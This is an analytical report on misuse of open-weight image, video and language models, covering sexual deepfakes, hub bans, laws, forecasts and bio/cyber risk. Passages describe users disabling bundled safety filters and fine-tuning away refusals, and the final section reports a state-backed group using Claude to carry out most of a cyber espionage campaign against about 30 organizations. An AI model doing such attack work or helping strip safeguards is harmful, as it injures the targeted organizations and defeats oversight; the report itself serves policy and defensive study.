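Tripling the chance of success at one step cuts the wait to a third, while tripling it at all five cuts the wait by a factor of 243. A model that only writes better scam emails would therefore make less difference than one might expect, because the criminal still has to get through the other steps. This fits evidence from the dark web forum Dread, where most mentions of AI in fraud discussions concerned preparation.

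The order in which harms appear can therefore change even if people want the same things. A tool that helped with every stage of a fraud could make the first successful fraud happen years earlier. Fake images would appear later if making one took several difficult steps.

A single early case also proves little, because even with an average wait of five years, the chance of a success in the first year is about 17% in this calculation. Real attempts are less regular, since criminals learn from failure and someone who is good at one step may be good at the next. The numbers here are invented, so we can't use them to predict how long any real fraud will take.

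### Could the order reflect what people can see?

All of these explanations depend on the assumption that sexual images and copied likenesses came first, but these harms may just have been the easiest to find. Anyone can count public adapters on a hub, whereas CSAM circulates in hidden forums, fraud victims may not tell anyone, and private use at home leaves no public record.

The toy calculation can show how large this effect might be. Suppose that someone records only one in 10,000 fake images but half of all successful frauds. People make 100 fake images a day from the start, so the first recorded image would come after 100 days on average. But with the improved tool, the first recorded fraud would come after about 16 days.

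Counts of real cases also vary greatly with where researchers look.

| Count | Where the researchers looked | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|
| Ajder and colleagues | Public video sites, 2019 | 96% of deepfake videos |
| Wang, Xu and Lin | Models on eight hubs that openly advertised restricted content, to May 2026 | 76% of models |
| Marchal and colleagues | Media reports of misuse, January 2023 to March 2024 | 13% of recorded tactics |

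In the 191 cases Marchal and colleagues collected, the most common aim was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products or services (21%) and fraud (18%). Harassment accounted for about 6%. From these figures, sexual abuse might seem like a minor problem.

Much of the difference comes from how they sorted the cases. They recorded NCII 24 times, but classified 11 of these under making money because someone was selling the images or the service. Their listed search terms included "deepfake", "manipulat" and "false" but no word for nudity or pornography, whereas Deeptrace had searched for pornography by name. They also acknowledged that impersonation and similar tactics may attract more media attention. A report of one faked phone call could count as much as a report of a website that had made thousands of nudes.

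Their data start more than four months after Stable Diffusion's release and combine open and closed models, so they can't show what came first in 2022. Later totals don't show this either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI-generated sexual content has become more prevalent, but its chart of incidents from the OECD's monitor groups everything involving "content generation" into one series, so it can't show whether sexual images grew faster than scams.

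The media reports give stronger evidence for copied likenesses as an early harm than for sexual images. Impersonation was the most common tactic, with 56 of the 258 entries. Adding non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and other uses of a real person's likeness brings the total to 100. Most of the impersonations used a cloned voice or a video, so this is evidence about copying people in general, not about adapters for image models.

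Fraud could be much more common than reported. According to Fortune, the 2019 voice fraud became public only because the victim's insurer wanted to raise awareness, and the victim company remained anonymous. Investigators also rarely know which model a criminal used, because a recording of a phone call doesn't include that information the way an adapter's page on a hub usually does.

But a lot of sexual abuse also goes unnoticed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that material about famous people was much easier to notice. The 50 most targeted celebrities accounted for 38% of the celebrity material, and one of them appeared in 38 separate discussions. Private individuals each appeared in only a few items, which rarely spread beyond the original discussion. *Deepfakes on Demand* suggests that uploaders on hubs may also hide a sexual purpose to comply with the rules. Correcting for hidden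 cases would therefore raise the counts of both sexual images and fraud.

Political fakes are somewhere in between, because their makers may conceal the tool but need the public to see the picture. If open models had produced many influential political fakes in the autumn of 2022, fact-checkers should have come across at least the pictures. The lack of recorded cases is therefore better evidence of rarity for these fakes than for fraud. It is weaker evidence about fakes that people sent to small private groups.

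The objection doesn't undermine the finding that sexual deepfakes appeared within days of Stable Diffusion's release, because hidden fraud could not change those dates. Nor does it undermine the finding that sexual content and copied characters were common among shared tools, at least for models that people advertised openly, since the survey of eight hubs included an about equally thorough search for political and extremist models. The claims that no other harm came as early and that celebrities became victims before private individuals are much less secure. Nobody can yet say when someone first used an open model for fraud.

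Records of prompts could help researchers study private use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified about half of the fiction prompts it examined as fanfiction and more than a quarter as sexually explicit, and describes both figures as underestimates. Borrowed characters and sexual content were prominent even though these users were writing to a language model rather than competing for attention on a hub. Companies that host open image models could publish similar counts from the day of each release, without identifying anyone. These counts would miss use on home computers, so researchers would also need anonymous surveys or data from devices that police have seized.

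Banks and police would need to record whether a voice or picture used in a fraud was synthetic, how they established this and, if possible, which model produced it. Much of the material needed to study political fakes is already in fact-checkers' archives. Researchers could run the same model-identification software on those archives and on sexual images posted in the same weeks, starting in August 2022. The results would be least reliable for edited photographs.

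## Do safeguards and removals delay these harms?

If people made sexual images and copied likenesses first because these were easy to make, making them harder to produce should delay them. Developers can try this before a release, hubs can remove files afterward, and governments can punish people or act against websites. It is difficult to tell whether any of this works, because a fall in abuse on one site may only mean that users moved to another, and people may avoid a model because it is safer or because they dislike it for other reasons.

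### Filtering the training data

Stability AI released three generations of image models within a year, which allows a rough comparison. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on web images that included pornography, which the company filtered out for version 2.0. Its technical report on SDXL, released in July 2023, gave no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for models based on each generation, and for images using the terms "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". They report the ratio of NSFW models to other models, from which the number of other models can be calculated.

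| Base model | NSFW models | Other models | NSFW models per 100 others | Image search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | About 76,000 | 49 | At least 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | About 930 | 20 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | About 28,000 | 69 | At least 300,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues report a strong association between filtering and less sexual use, but say that changes in design or users' preferences may have contributed. Hobbyists built about 200 times fewer NSFW models with version 2 than with version 1. Most of that gap reflects version 2's unpopularity, since they built very few models of any kind with it. As a share of all models built with each version, NSFW models were about 60% less common with version 2.

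Filtering may also have made version 2 less popular, since many users wanted adult images. Others disliked it because artists' names no longer worked in prompts, and the counts don't distinguish between the two reasons.

The filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 probably did little to delay abuse overall, because people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1. The same filter might have delayed abuse longer in August 2022, when no comparable open model existed, because people would have had to train a model on pornography before they could make the first fake nudes. This is untested, because Stability AI released the unfiltered model first.

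DALL-E 2 seems to have been misused less. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers did get it to produce some NSFW content. OpenAI filtered the training data, but it also kept the weights private and checked prompts and images, so the difference can't be attributed to the filter alone.

Wan 2.1 is a less encouraging case. Hobbyists adapted it for pornography within about a day, despite Alibaba's filtering. Either the filter missed a lot of pornographic material or users quickly restored the model's ability to generate it, and Alibaba has published too little to show which.

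### Training that resists alteration

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a filtered model on sexual images, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always restore the ability to generate them. Some researchers therefore try to make fine-tuning harder. They start with "unlearning", which means training a finished model further so that it no longer produces certain content. Most unlearning methods are fragile, and a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning can partly undo them.

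Newer methods last longer. In a 2025 experiment that Kamachee and colleagues describe, Abdalla and colleagues altered image models so that they resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on NSFW content, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly. The altered models could still learn from harmless pictures, which matters because hobbyists would probably avoid a model they couldn't customize at all.

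This is a laboratory result, and the method makes misuse harder but does not prevent it. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten video models, and none of the models' technical reports mentions unlearning or similar training, or testing what the model could do after fine-tuning. So there is no evidence yet of how long such training would remain effective once thousands of hobbyists had the weights.

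Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that such precautions are pointless because unfiltered models are already available. They point out that many offenders are teenagers with little skill, who may give up if the abuse takes more effort. They compare the situation to online piracy, where determined people can always find a free copy, but one review concluded that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%.

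They also argue that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, came out in March 2022, and researchers reported in December 2023 that it contained CSAM. Its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original.

The comparison with piracy is imperfect because everyone who wants a free film has to find one, while only one person has to restore a model's missing ability. If that costs $5,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is 50 cents per person, and the downloaders need no skill. Teenagers who use nudification apps don't retrain anything, so a safeguard in the base model affects them only if it stops the people who build the apps.

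Making retraining harder is therefore most likely to deter people who would have to do it themselves, such as someone who wants content so unusual that nobody else has made a model for it. It could also delay abuse in the first days after a release, before anyone has shared an altered version. After that, any further delay depends largely on how easily people can find the altered version, which the hubs partly control.

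### What hubs can do

Gorwa and Veale describe four ways hubs have tried to control models: license terms, access limits, automated checks, and rules developed in public. They consider these important but limited. Hubs also have options other than keeping or deleting a model. Hugging Face considered leaving GPT-4chan online without its demo, but eventually blocked the model. One user objected to the block, arguing that "a model is a tool."

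License terms seem to have had little effect. The Stable Video Diffusion license prohibits NCII in two sections, yet the model had the largest share of NSFW search results on Reddit of the ten video models. Those results include lawful pornography, so they don't prove that people broke the license, but the terms didn't keep the model out of communities where abuse was likely.

Safety filters that come with a model are also weak protection. In their survey of eight hubs, Wang and colleagues found 1,141 complete models that openly advertised restricted content. Only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. They also found 66 models whose makers had disguised sensitive words in the name, which would defeat a simple keyword check.

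Thorn's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) presents Civitai's own figures on CSAM, which Thorn did not verify. Civitai said it had sent 72 reports to the American CyberTipline in the first half of 2024, but it couldn't yet say how many models it had removed for their ability to produce CSAM.

By that October, Civitai had reported blocking more than 400 uploads of such models. That figure counts attempts, and one person may have made several. It is reasonable evidence that Civitai kept some of these models from a large public audience, but it doesn't show whether the uploaders gave up. Offenders were still sharing such models on the dark web in December 2025, and the IWF warns that adapters are especially hard to remove because the files are small and work offline.

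Civitai's system also relied heavily on people noticing problems. According to Portnoff, the company did not test new models before they went online because it lacked the hardware and automated tools. When a user reported a model and moderators confirmed the problem, Civitai removed it and added its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, to a list that blocked future uploads of the same file. The list could not block newly trained models, because each has a new hash. Civitai also did not search its existing collection for other copies of the removed file.

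### Civitai's two bans

Civitai acted against likenesses of real people in two stages. The first was an August 2024 ban on paid requests for them. The ban may have reduced the number of requests, but Ghosh and colleagues found that it did not end them. It also did not restrict the models themselves, and Flux was causing a jump in uploads at the time.

In May 2025 Civitai banned the models too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the decision to payment processors, which did not want to be associated with this material. Kamachee and colleagues also mention new regulations, and Congress was passing a law on such images at the time. Critics had been writing about deepfakes on Civitai since 2023, so commercial pressure probably did more than publicity to cause the ban.

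Early in May, Civitai indicated that it would have to change its rules, and some users began organizing on Discord to save copies of models. When the company announced the ban, it gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models, and the copying sped up. The notice was fair to people who had uploaded harmless work, but it also helped the users saving copies.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Wagner and Cetinic that 404 Media cites. Its reporter compared their list of deleted models with an archive site and found that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face by July. Roughly a tenth were therefore public again within about two months. The share may have been much higher, because hundreds of people were still looking for more in a Discord channel, and nobody knows how many copies people kept on their own computers.

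The uploaders gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not have found them. This hid the files from moderators, but also from casual visitors, who could find them only if they already knew about the archive.

### Hugging Face's response

It is debatable whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. The company prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", and Kamachee and colleagues say the models violated this policy. 404 Media notes that the policy didn't explicitly forbid models of real people, which can also make satire or ordinary portraits. For example, two of the copied models depicted Russia's president. A rule about sexual images is hard to apply to a file that contains only a face, even when its history strongly suggests how people will use it.

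Hugging Face removed some of the models, but slowly. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated requests, and that others were still online after the removals.

Wang and colleagues later examined how the archive used Hugging Face for storage. They traced 3,820 files that fit their definition of harmful models to 942 repositories (project pages) belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had missing or empty descriptions, which makes them hard to find on a site that relies heavily on user reports. But the small number of accounts suggests that a determined host could remove much of the collection fairly quickly.

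### Did the bans reduce the total?

The survey by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a before-and-after measurement of Civitai's changes. However, it examines an earlier tightening of the site's rules, on April 23, 2025, and covers all models that advertised restricted content. Most of these models were sexual, and few were likenesses.

The day after the change, a large batch of Civitai models appeared on the archive. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but everything they found on the archive was a copy or link from another site, so the models may not have left Civitai. A batch of that size on one day looks more like bulk copying than many developers separately deciding to move.

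Civitai received 451 new uploads of such models in April and 446 in May, which suggests that the stricter rules did not discourage people from making them. However, the survey's data run to May 2026, so it may have missed models from both months that Civitai had since deleted. The figures are also weak evidence about the effect of the ban on real people, which came later.

Of the 8,318 models the survey found on the archive, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but remained available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that 63% of the sexual models 4chan users shared through an archive had disappeared from their original site at least once, but people could still download them. Neither figure measures the share of removed models that survive, because a model that vanished completely would not appear in an archive, and 4chan users have no reason to share dead links.

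Some of the sharing may have moved to 4chan after the May ban. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in tool-sharing there in July and August 2025 and suggest that people had come from Civitai. But they only began collecting data in June, so they couldn't compare the rise with the level before the ban.

Civitai's ban made likenesses harder to find by chance, because tens of thousands disappeared from the largest site for such models. It probably deterred some casual users, though nobody has measured how many. It did much less to stop people who knew where to look. To do better, a hub would have to block such models when people upload them, as *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends. Wang and colleagues also suggest that hubs share the hashes of models they remove. Both proposals are sensible, but neither team could test them.

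Like hubs, companies that run image generators for customers can apply such checks, because they can inspect each request, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models available from two such companies.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images promptly when notified. The law does not regulate the models used to generate these images.

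A week after the House vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed, saying a critical service provider had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether the two events reduced activity elsewhere, using counts of weekly posts on 4chan and two unnamed websites from November 2024 to September 2025.

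A simple count before and after would be misleading if all pornography on these sites was growing. The researchers therefore built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of sections devoted to other pornography that had followed the deepfake section closely before the vote. The estimated effect in week t is

gap(t) = y(t) − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ(t)

Here y(t) is the number of posts in the deepfake section, xⱼ(t) is the number in comparison section j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. For example, if the deepfake section and the weighted mix of comparison sections each had 100 weekly posts before the vote, and later had 180 and 120, the gap would be 60.

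| Section | Average weekly gap after the vote | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan's Adult Requests board | 3,294 more posts | 0.10 |
| Deepfake section of website A | 737 more posts | 0.04 |
| "AI-generated" section of website B | 103 more posts | 0.02 |
| "Fakes" section of website B | 17 more posts | 0.54 |
| "Celebrities" section of website B | 65 fewer posts | 0.17 |

The researchers calculated the p-values by repeating the analysis as if each comparison section had been the one affected, then checking how unusual the real result was. The 4chan comparison had only ten sections in total, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.10.

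There is no sign here that the law and the closure reduced the abuse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also say that the events increased activity on some sites, but this is less certain. The rise on website A began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around a British deadline for websites to assess their risks. Civitai's ban came in the same period, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. Open video models were also improving quickly. This would have raised the number of AI deepfakes but not of ordinary pornography, so the comparison sections couldn't correct for it.

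The study also ended about eight months before platforms had to start removing images, so it tests whether the prospect of the law deterred people, not whether enforcing it works. Repeating the study with data from after May 2026 would be more informative. However, 4chan closed its Adult Requests board that month, so researchers would need to follow its users elsewhere.

### Laws on models and services

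Some newer laws cover the models themselves. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce CSAM. The bill was in the House of Lords when the IWF published its 2026 report, and the IWF expected it to become law within weeks. The government also planned to let bodies such as the IWF test models for this ability, which could reveal a problem before a model is released and used to harm anyone.

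At that time, the European Union was still negotiating a similar change to its directive on child sexual abuse. The proposal would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed to produce CSAM. It would not cover a nudification app designed only for pictures of adults.

The United States had no federal law that explicitly banned such models, according to the IWF, though prosecutors could charge people who made the images. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Arkansas law from April 2025 that goes further by letting the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used for deepfakes if it lacked reasonable safeguards.

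| Measure | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Images, and the platforms that show them |
| British offence on tools for CSAM | Models and other tools |
| Proposed EU directive on child sexual abuse | Models |
| Arkansas law of 2025 | Developers and providers of image generators |
| Manhattan seizure of September 2026 | Websites |

A law against possessing a model could apply to copies that no hub can delete, but police would first have to find them. No evidence yet shows that any of these measures delayed or reduced misuse.

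Authorities can act directly against websites that sell deepfakes. On September 14, 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 such sites under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The sites sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life, including actors, politicians and athletes. The office called it the largest known seizure of its kind.

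The Manhattan district attorney seized 12 deepfake porn sites under a state law against distributing such images, but nobody had been charged (Lane, 2026, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*). The seizure followed a complaint from one woman who had found images of herself. The district attorney acknowledged that many more sites were running and said he was interested in the companies that host them.

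Seizing a web address interrupts sales and makes the images harder to find, but it doesn't delete them or the models used to make them. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office says it will watch for the 12 sites to return under other addresses. If it publishes how many return and how soon, those figures would be a rare direct measure of how long a removal lasts.

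## What can be predicted about the next open-weight release?

Developers deciding what to filter and hotlines deciding what to look for have to act before anyone has misused a model, so they need to predict the harms. Researchers and companies made several forecasts between 2019 and 2023, and enough has happened since to judge how accurate those forecasts were.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

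OpenAI's *Better language models*, which introduced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, listed the malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI then published GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions, to study the risks between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes this plan.

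Nine months later the largest version came out, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse. The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no cases of it. Its research partners had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. This showed that extremists could do the same, but it wasn't evidence that any had. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once the text was more reliable and coherent.

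OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse the company feared from GPT-3, a closed successor to GPT-2, with the misuse it found. OpenAI first aimed its safeguards at dangers such as political disinformation, but it stopped hundreds of people with a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because past propagandists had written long articles by hand, but the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

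A group exercise from the same period went wrong in a more instructive way. In February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, police forces and government spent two days rating crimes that AI might enable over the next 15 years. They scored each crime for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat, relative to the other crimes on the list. The organizers then combined the scores:

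severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The ranking used the smaller of the two sums, so a crime had to be both likely and damaging to rank high. Audio and video impersonation ranked highest, and AI-written fake news was among the six worst. None of the 18 categories was specifically for sexual images of real people, although Reddit's face-swapping forum had opened more than a year earlier.

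The formula would probably have ranked such images low anyway, because the participants tended to give low harm scores to crimes that hurt one person at a time, such as stalking. Suppose a crime scores 1 for achievability, 1 for difficulty of defeat, −1 for harm and 0 for profit. Its severity is min(1 + 1, −1 + 0), or −1, however easy it is to commit. Forged art and music came last, partly because a forged painting has to fool a gallery, but the copies that illustrators complained about in 2022 didn't need to fool anybody.

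The participants were judging severity, not the order in which harms would appear, so it would be unfair to call their ranking a failed timeline. But anyone who had used it to decide what to prepare for first would have prepared for the wrong things.

In April 2022, OpenAI published a list of risks for DALL-E 2. Fawzi's *DALL·E 2* gives its six headings: explicit content, bias, harassment and exploitation, misinformation, economic effects, and copyright. Most of these problems have since occurred with open image models. But the list did not predict the order in which they would appear, and it is hard to disprove because it covered nearly everything that could go wrong.

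OpenAI's safeguards were a better guide to the early harms. According to *DALL·E 2*, the company filtered the training data and used other techniques to prevent realistic faces of real people. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that without the filter, the model would learn to make explicit images on request and might produce them by accident. Four months later, 4chan users reportedly used Stable Diffusion to combine nudity with real people's faces. But OpenAI also blocked violent and political images, so its filters can't be read as a ranking of harms either.

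The company also partly foresaw that people would misuse a model built by someone else. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) quotes the company's warning that showing off the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar tools. Casper and colleagues complained that the company had barely discussed such copycats.

In a post from autumn 2022, they named five dangers of image generators, including misinformation and copyright, and singled out intimate deepfakes as the most striking. Reddit had already banned forums that shared these deepfakes, so they were describing an existing harm more than predicting one. They did predict that simpler interfaces and more realistic pictures would make targeted harassment easier. They also asked what would happen when someone copied and released a video generator, which hobbyists showed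 in early 2025.

In March 2023, days after LLaMA leaked, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that a wave of disinformation was unlikely, because the cost of writing lies had never held propagandists back. Similarly, spammers have less trouble writing emails than finding the few people who will fall for them. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* makes the same point, that AI reduces costs but does not offer new capabilities.

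Narayanan and Kapoor also said that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed rare for the next few months. They knew of no documented malicious use of earlier open models apart from one research study, but this left out Kilcher, who had used GPT-J for his hateful bots the year before.

Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast about disinformation held up well. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they revisited it after a year of elections and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. They were assessing their own forecast, but the security publication Lawfare reports that several other analyses also found the fears largely overblown, even though foreign governments had used AI to try to influence the American election. The result for fraud is less clear, because most of the criminal chatbots that researchers could identify ran on closed models.

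The two forecasts that held up best started with the people who might misuse a model, while OpenAI's list for GPT-2 and the workshop's ranking started with what a machine could produce. Casper and colleagues asked who was already making sexual deepfakes and what stopped others from joining in, and Narayanan and Kapoor asked what a propagandist lacks. The workshop's organizers admitted that election worries in the news had probably influenced the scores. Casper and colleagues suspected that deepfake policy focused on misinformation because politicians are its likely victims.

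Five forecasts are too few to prove that one approach is better, especially since it is easy to pick out the correct ones afterward. But the same two questions also explain much of the order in which harms have been recorded since 2022, so they are a sensible place to start.

### A forecast for a video model with sound

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a video model on Hugging Face and says it filtered sexual material out of the training data. The model takes a sentence, one photograph and a short voice recording, and produces ten seconds of realistic video in which the person in the photograph speaks. It runs on an expensive home graphics card. What will people misuse it for, and when?

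Prediction starts with finding out who already wants the output. Customers for sexual video are easy to find. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count by the research company Graphika of 34 providers of synthetic intimate images, whose websites had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Fans want videos of cartoon characters and singers. Far fewer people are fraudsters or propagandists, who want realistic videos of people talking.

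The next factor is the number of steps between the file and the harm. Sexual videos take the fewest steps, fake news clips take more, and fraud takes the most.

This video model accepts a photograph, so private individuals are at risk from the first day, without anyone having to train an adapter. The cost of adapting the model therefore matters less than it did in 2022. Hardware could still slow people down. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored language models and copies it examined had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that runs easily on home computers. If the video model needed a data center, most hobbyists would have to wait for someone to compress it.

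The training data is the hardest thing to judge from outside. A thorough filter would make the first sexual videos look bad, and might delay the harm by some weeks. But Alibaba said it had filtered the data for Wan 2.1, and the delay was a day at most. Unless the next model's developer publishes what it removed, a forecaster should assume a short delay.

Because Civitai bans likenesses of real people, people will probably share the model's adapters for them on archives and forums, where researchers will find them later. Deleting the original would not remove the copies. Only 24% of the accounts that made uncensored language models also repackaged them, so other accounts did most of the copying. In one case, other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of one maker's 192 models.

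The forecast below is based on these answers and the delays recorded for earlier models. The percentages are judgments and apply only if the model becomes one of the three most used open video models within a month.

| Expected event | Window after release | Confidence | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists share pornographic videos of invented adults | 3 days | 95% | None on large public forums after two weeks |
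| Hobbyists share videos that copy famous characters or singers' voices | 1 week | 90% | Hardly any after a month |
| Someone shares a sexual video of an identifiable person without consent | 2 weeks | 85% | Researchers who watch the known forums find none in two months |
| A nudification app or website runs on the model | 3 months | 70% | None among the popular services after six months |
| A hotline links CSAM to the model | 6 months | 60% | Analysts test for it and find none in a year |
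| Fact-checkers trace a fake news video with a million views to the model | 6 months | 35% | Several cases in the first month |
| Investigators trace a successful fraud to the model | 12 months | 10% | Several cases in the first three months |

The first row is the earliest sign that people have started adapting the model for sexual content, though it is not a harm in itself. The fifth row gives the time of discovery, but offenders may well make such material in the first week, and a hotline should prepare for that. The last two percentages are low partly because investigators rarely learn which model someone used, so the true chance that a criminal uses the model is higher than 10%.

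There is a simple starting point for figures like these. If an event followed s of the last n releases, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance after the next one at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Sexual use followed the releases of Stable Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1 within 12 weeks, so the rule of succession gives an 80% chance that the same will happen with the next release. The table gives a higher probability because the reasons for the early use are well understood and the communities now have better tools. For a reader who doubts those explanations, an estimate closer to 80% is reasonable.

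Anyone can grade the forecast afterward with the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened in time and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it fails. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25, so the procedure is useless unless its average is below 0.25.

The predicted order of harms needs a separate test because, for Flux, HunyuanVideo and Wan, nobody looked for faked disasters or copied artists as hard as they looked for pornography. Researchers would have to write down their search terms for every category before the release and spend equal time on each. If fraud or political fakes then appeared first, the main idea behind the forecast would be wrong, even if most of the individual dates were right.

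### Where the forecast can fail

Popularity is difficult to predict. This procedure would have been wrong about Mochi 1, whose developer mentioned no filtering. Many people wanted sexual videos, but they made few with it. The procedure also depends on demand that someone can already observe, so it would miss a use that nobody thinks of until the model exists.

The first harm is not necessarily the worst. If a release were certain to cause 1,000 cases of abuse in its first month, and also added a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would kill a million people within five years, the expected number of deaths would be 1,000. But there would be a 999-in-1,000 chance that a timeline showed only the abuse.

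Past releases cannot rule out such an attack. If n similar releases have passed without one, the highest risk per release that is still compatible with that record, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 10 releases have passed without a particular harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability per release is about 26%. After 100 such releases, the bound is about 3%. Nobody thinks the real risk is near 26%, but the evidence for a lower figure has to come from biology, computer security and tests of the models, because the record of releases without the harm is too short. That record is also weaker evidence about newer models, which are more capable than the ones in it.

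### The argument over marginal risk

Predicting that people will misuse a model doesn't show that releasing it makes the world worse. Open video models can already produce sexual videos, so the hypothetical model above would add mainly the victim's voice. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that critics of open models should demonstrate this added harm, which they call marginal risk. They ask researchers to identify the threat, describe the risk and defenses that exist without open models, give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily society could defend itself, and state their assumptions. They found that research on most kinds of misuse was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

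Assessing marginal risk helps separate cases that look alike. The marginal risk from Stable Diffusion, for example, was high for fake nudes but low for the fake flood in Shizuoka. This approach also guards against self-interested claims. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in the LLaMA essay that companies selling closed models benefit when people believe, without evidence, that open ones are dangerous.

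The main weakness is the choice of comparison. If each release is compared with the last one, every increase in risk can look small. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total, yet no single developer appears responsible. A comparison with closed models has a different problem, because a company can withdraw or repair a closed model after the first attack.

Casper and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, who should list all the foreseeable harms and benefits and explain why the benefits are greater. They thought image generators failed this test because they saw little social benefit in them beyond entertainment. A commenter on their post disagreed, arguing that free tools help amateur artists who can't afford paid ones, and preferred to punish abuse through the law.

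Marginal risk is a reasonable test for a single release when the harm is common and measurable. For rare disasters, the evidence needed to apply the test may not exist until the disaster happens. In those cases it makes more sense to set a capability threshold in advance and measure every model against it, regardless of what competitors have already published.

### Biological and cyber attacks

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI took these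 results as support for the release.

This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses, because anyone with the weights can remove refusals. However, the developer was testing its own product, and an outside group with more money or better ideas might get more out of the model. The comparison is also more than a year old, and open models have improved a great deal since.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to closed models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An open model with the same ability would not keep those safeguards. But tests of knowledge or planning don't cover most of what an attack requires. An attacker also has to obtain materials and do laboratory work without dying or getting caught, and no evidence so far shows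 that an open model has helped anyone complete all of those steps.

Filtering the training data looks more promising for dangerous biology than for nudity. Few people have the skill and the motive to undo a biology filter, whereas thousands of hobbyists want to restore sexual content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch without text on dangerous biology. The models showed no visible loss of other abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to restore that knowledge. However, they were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

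Cyberattacks are closer to ordinary misuse because criminals already carry them out constantly. An open model can help these criminals, but defenders can also use it to find the same weaknesses first. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of a transformation in cybercrime through 2025 in the forums they studied, but those forums are least informative about organized groups, which are the most able to use a strong model well.

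### Would AI agents bring the later harms forward?

Fraud and hacking probably appear late because they take many steps. An AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions with limited supervision, could help with most of those steps at once. In the toy calculation, improving every step cut the average wait for a fraud from five years to eight days.

At least one real case involved a closed model. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and humans stepped in for a few decisions. Claude's output sometimes included false findings, so the attackers had to check it. The attackers were already skilled and used Claude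 to save labor, so the case doesn't show beginners gaining an ability they lacked.

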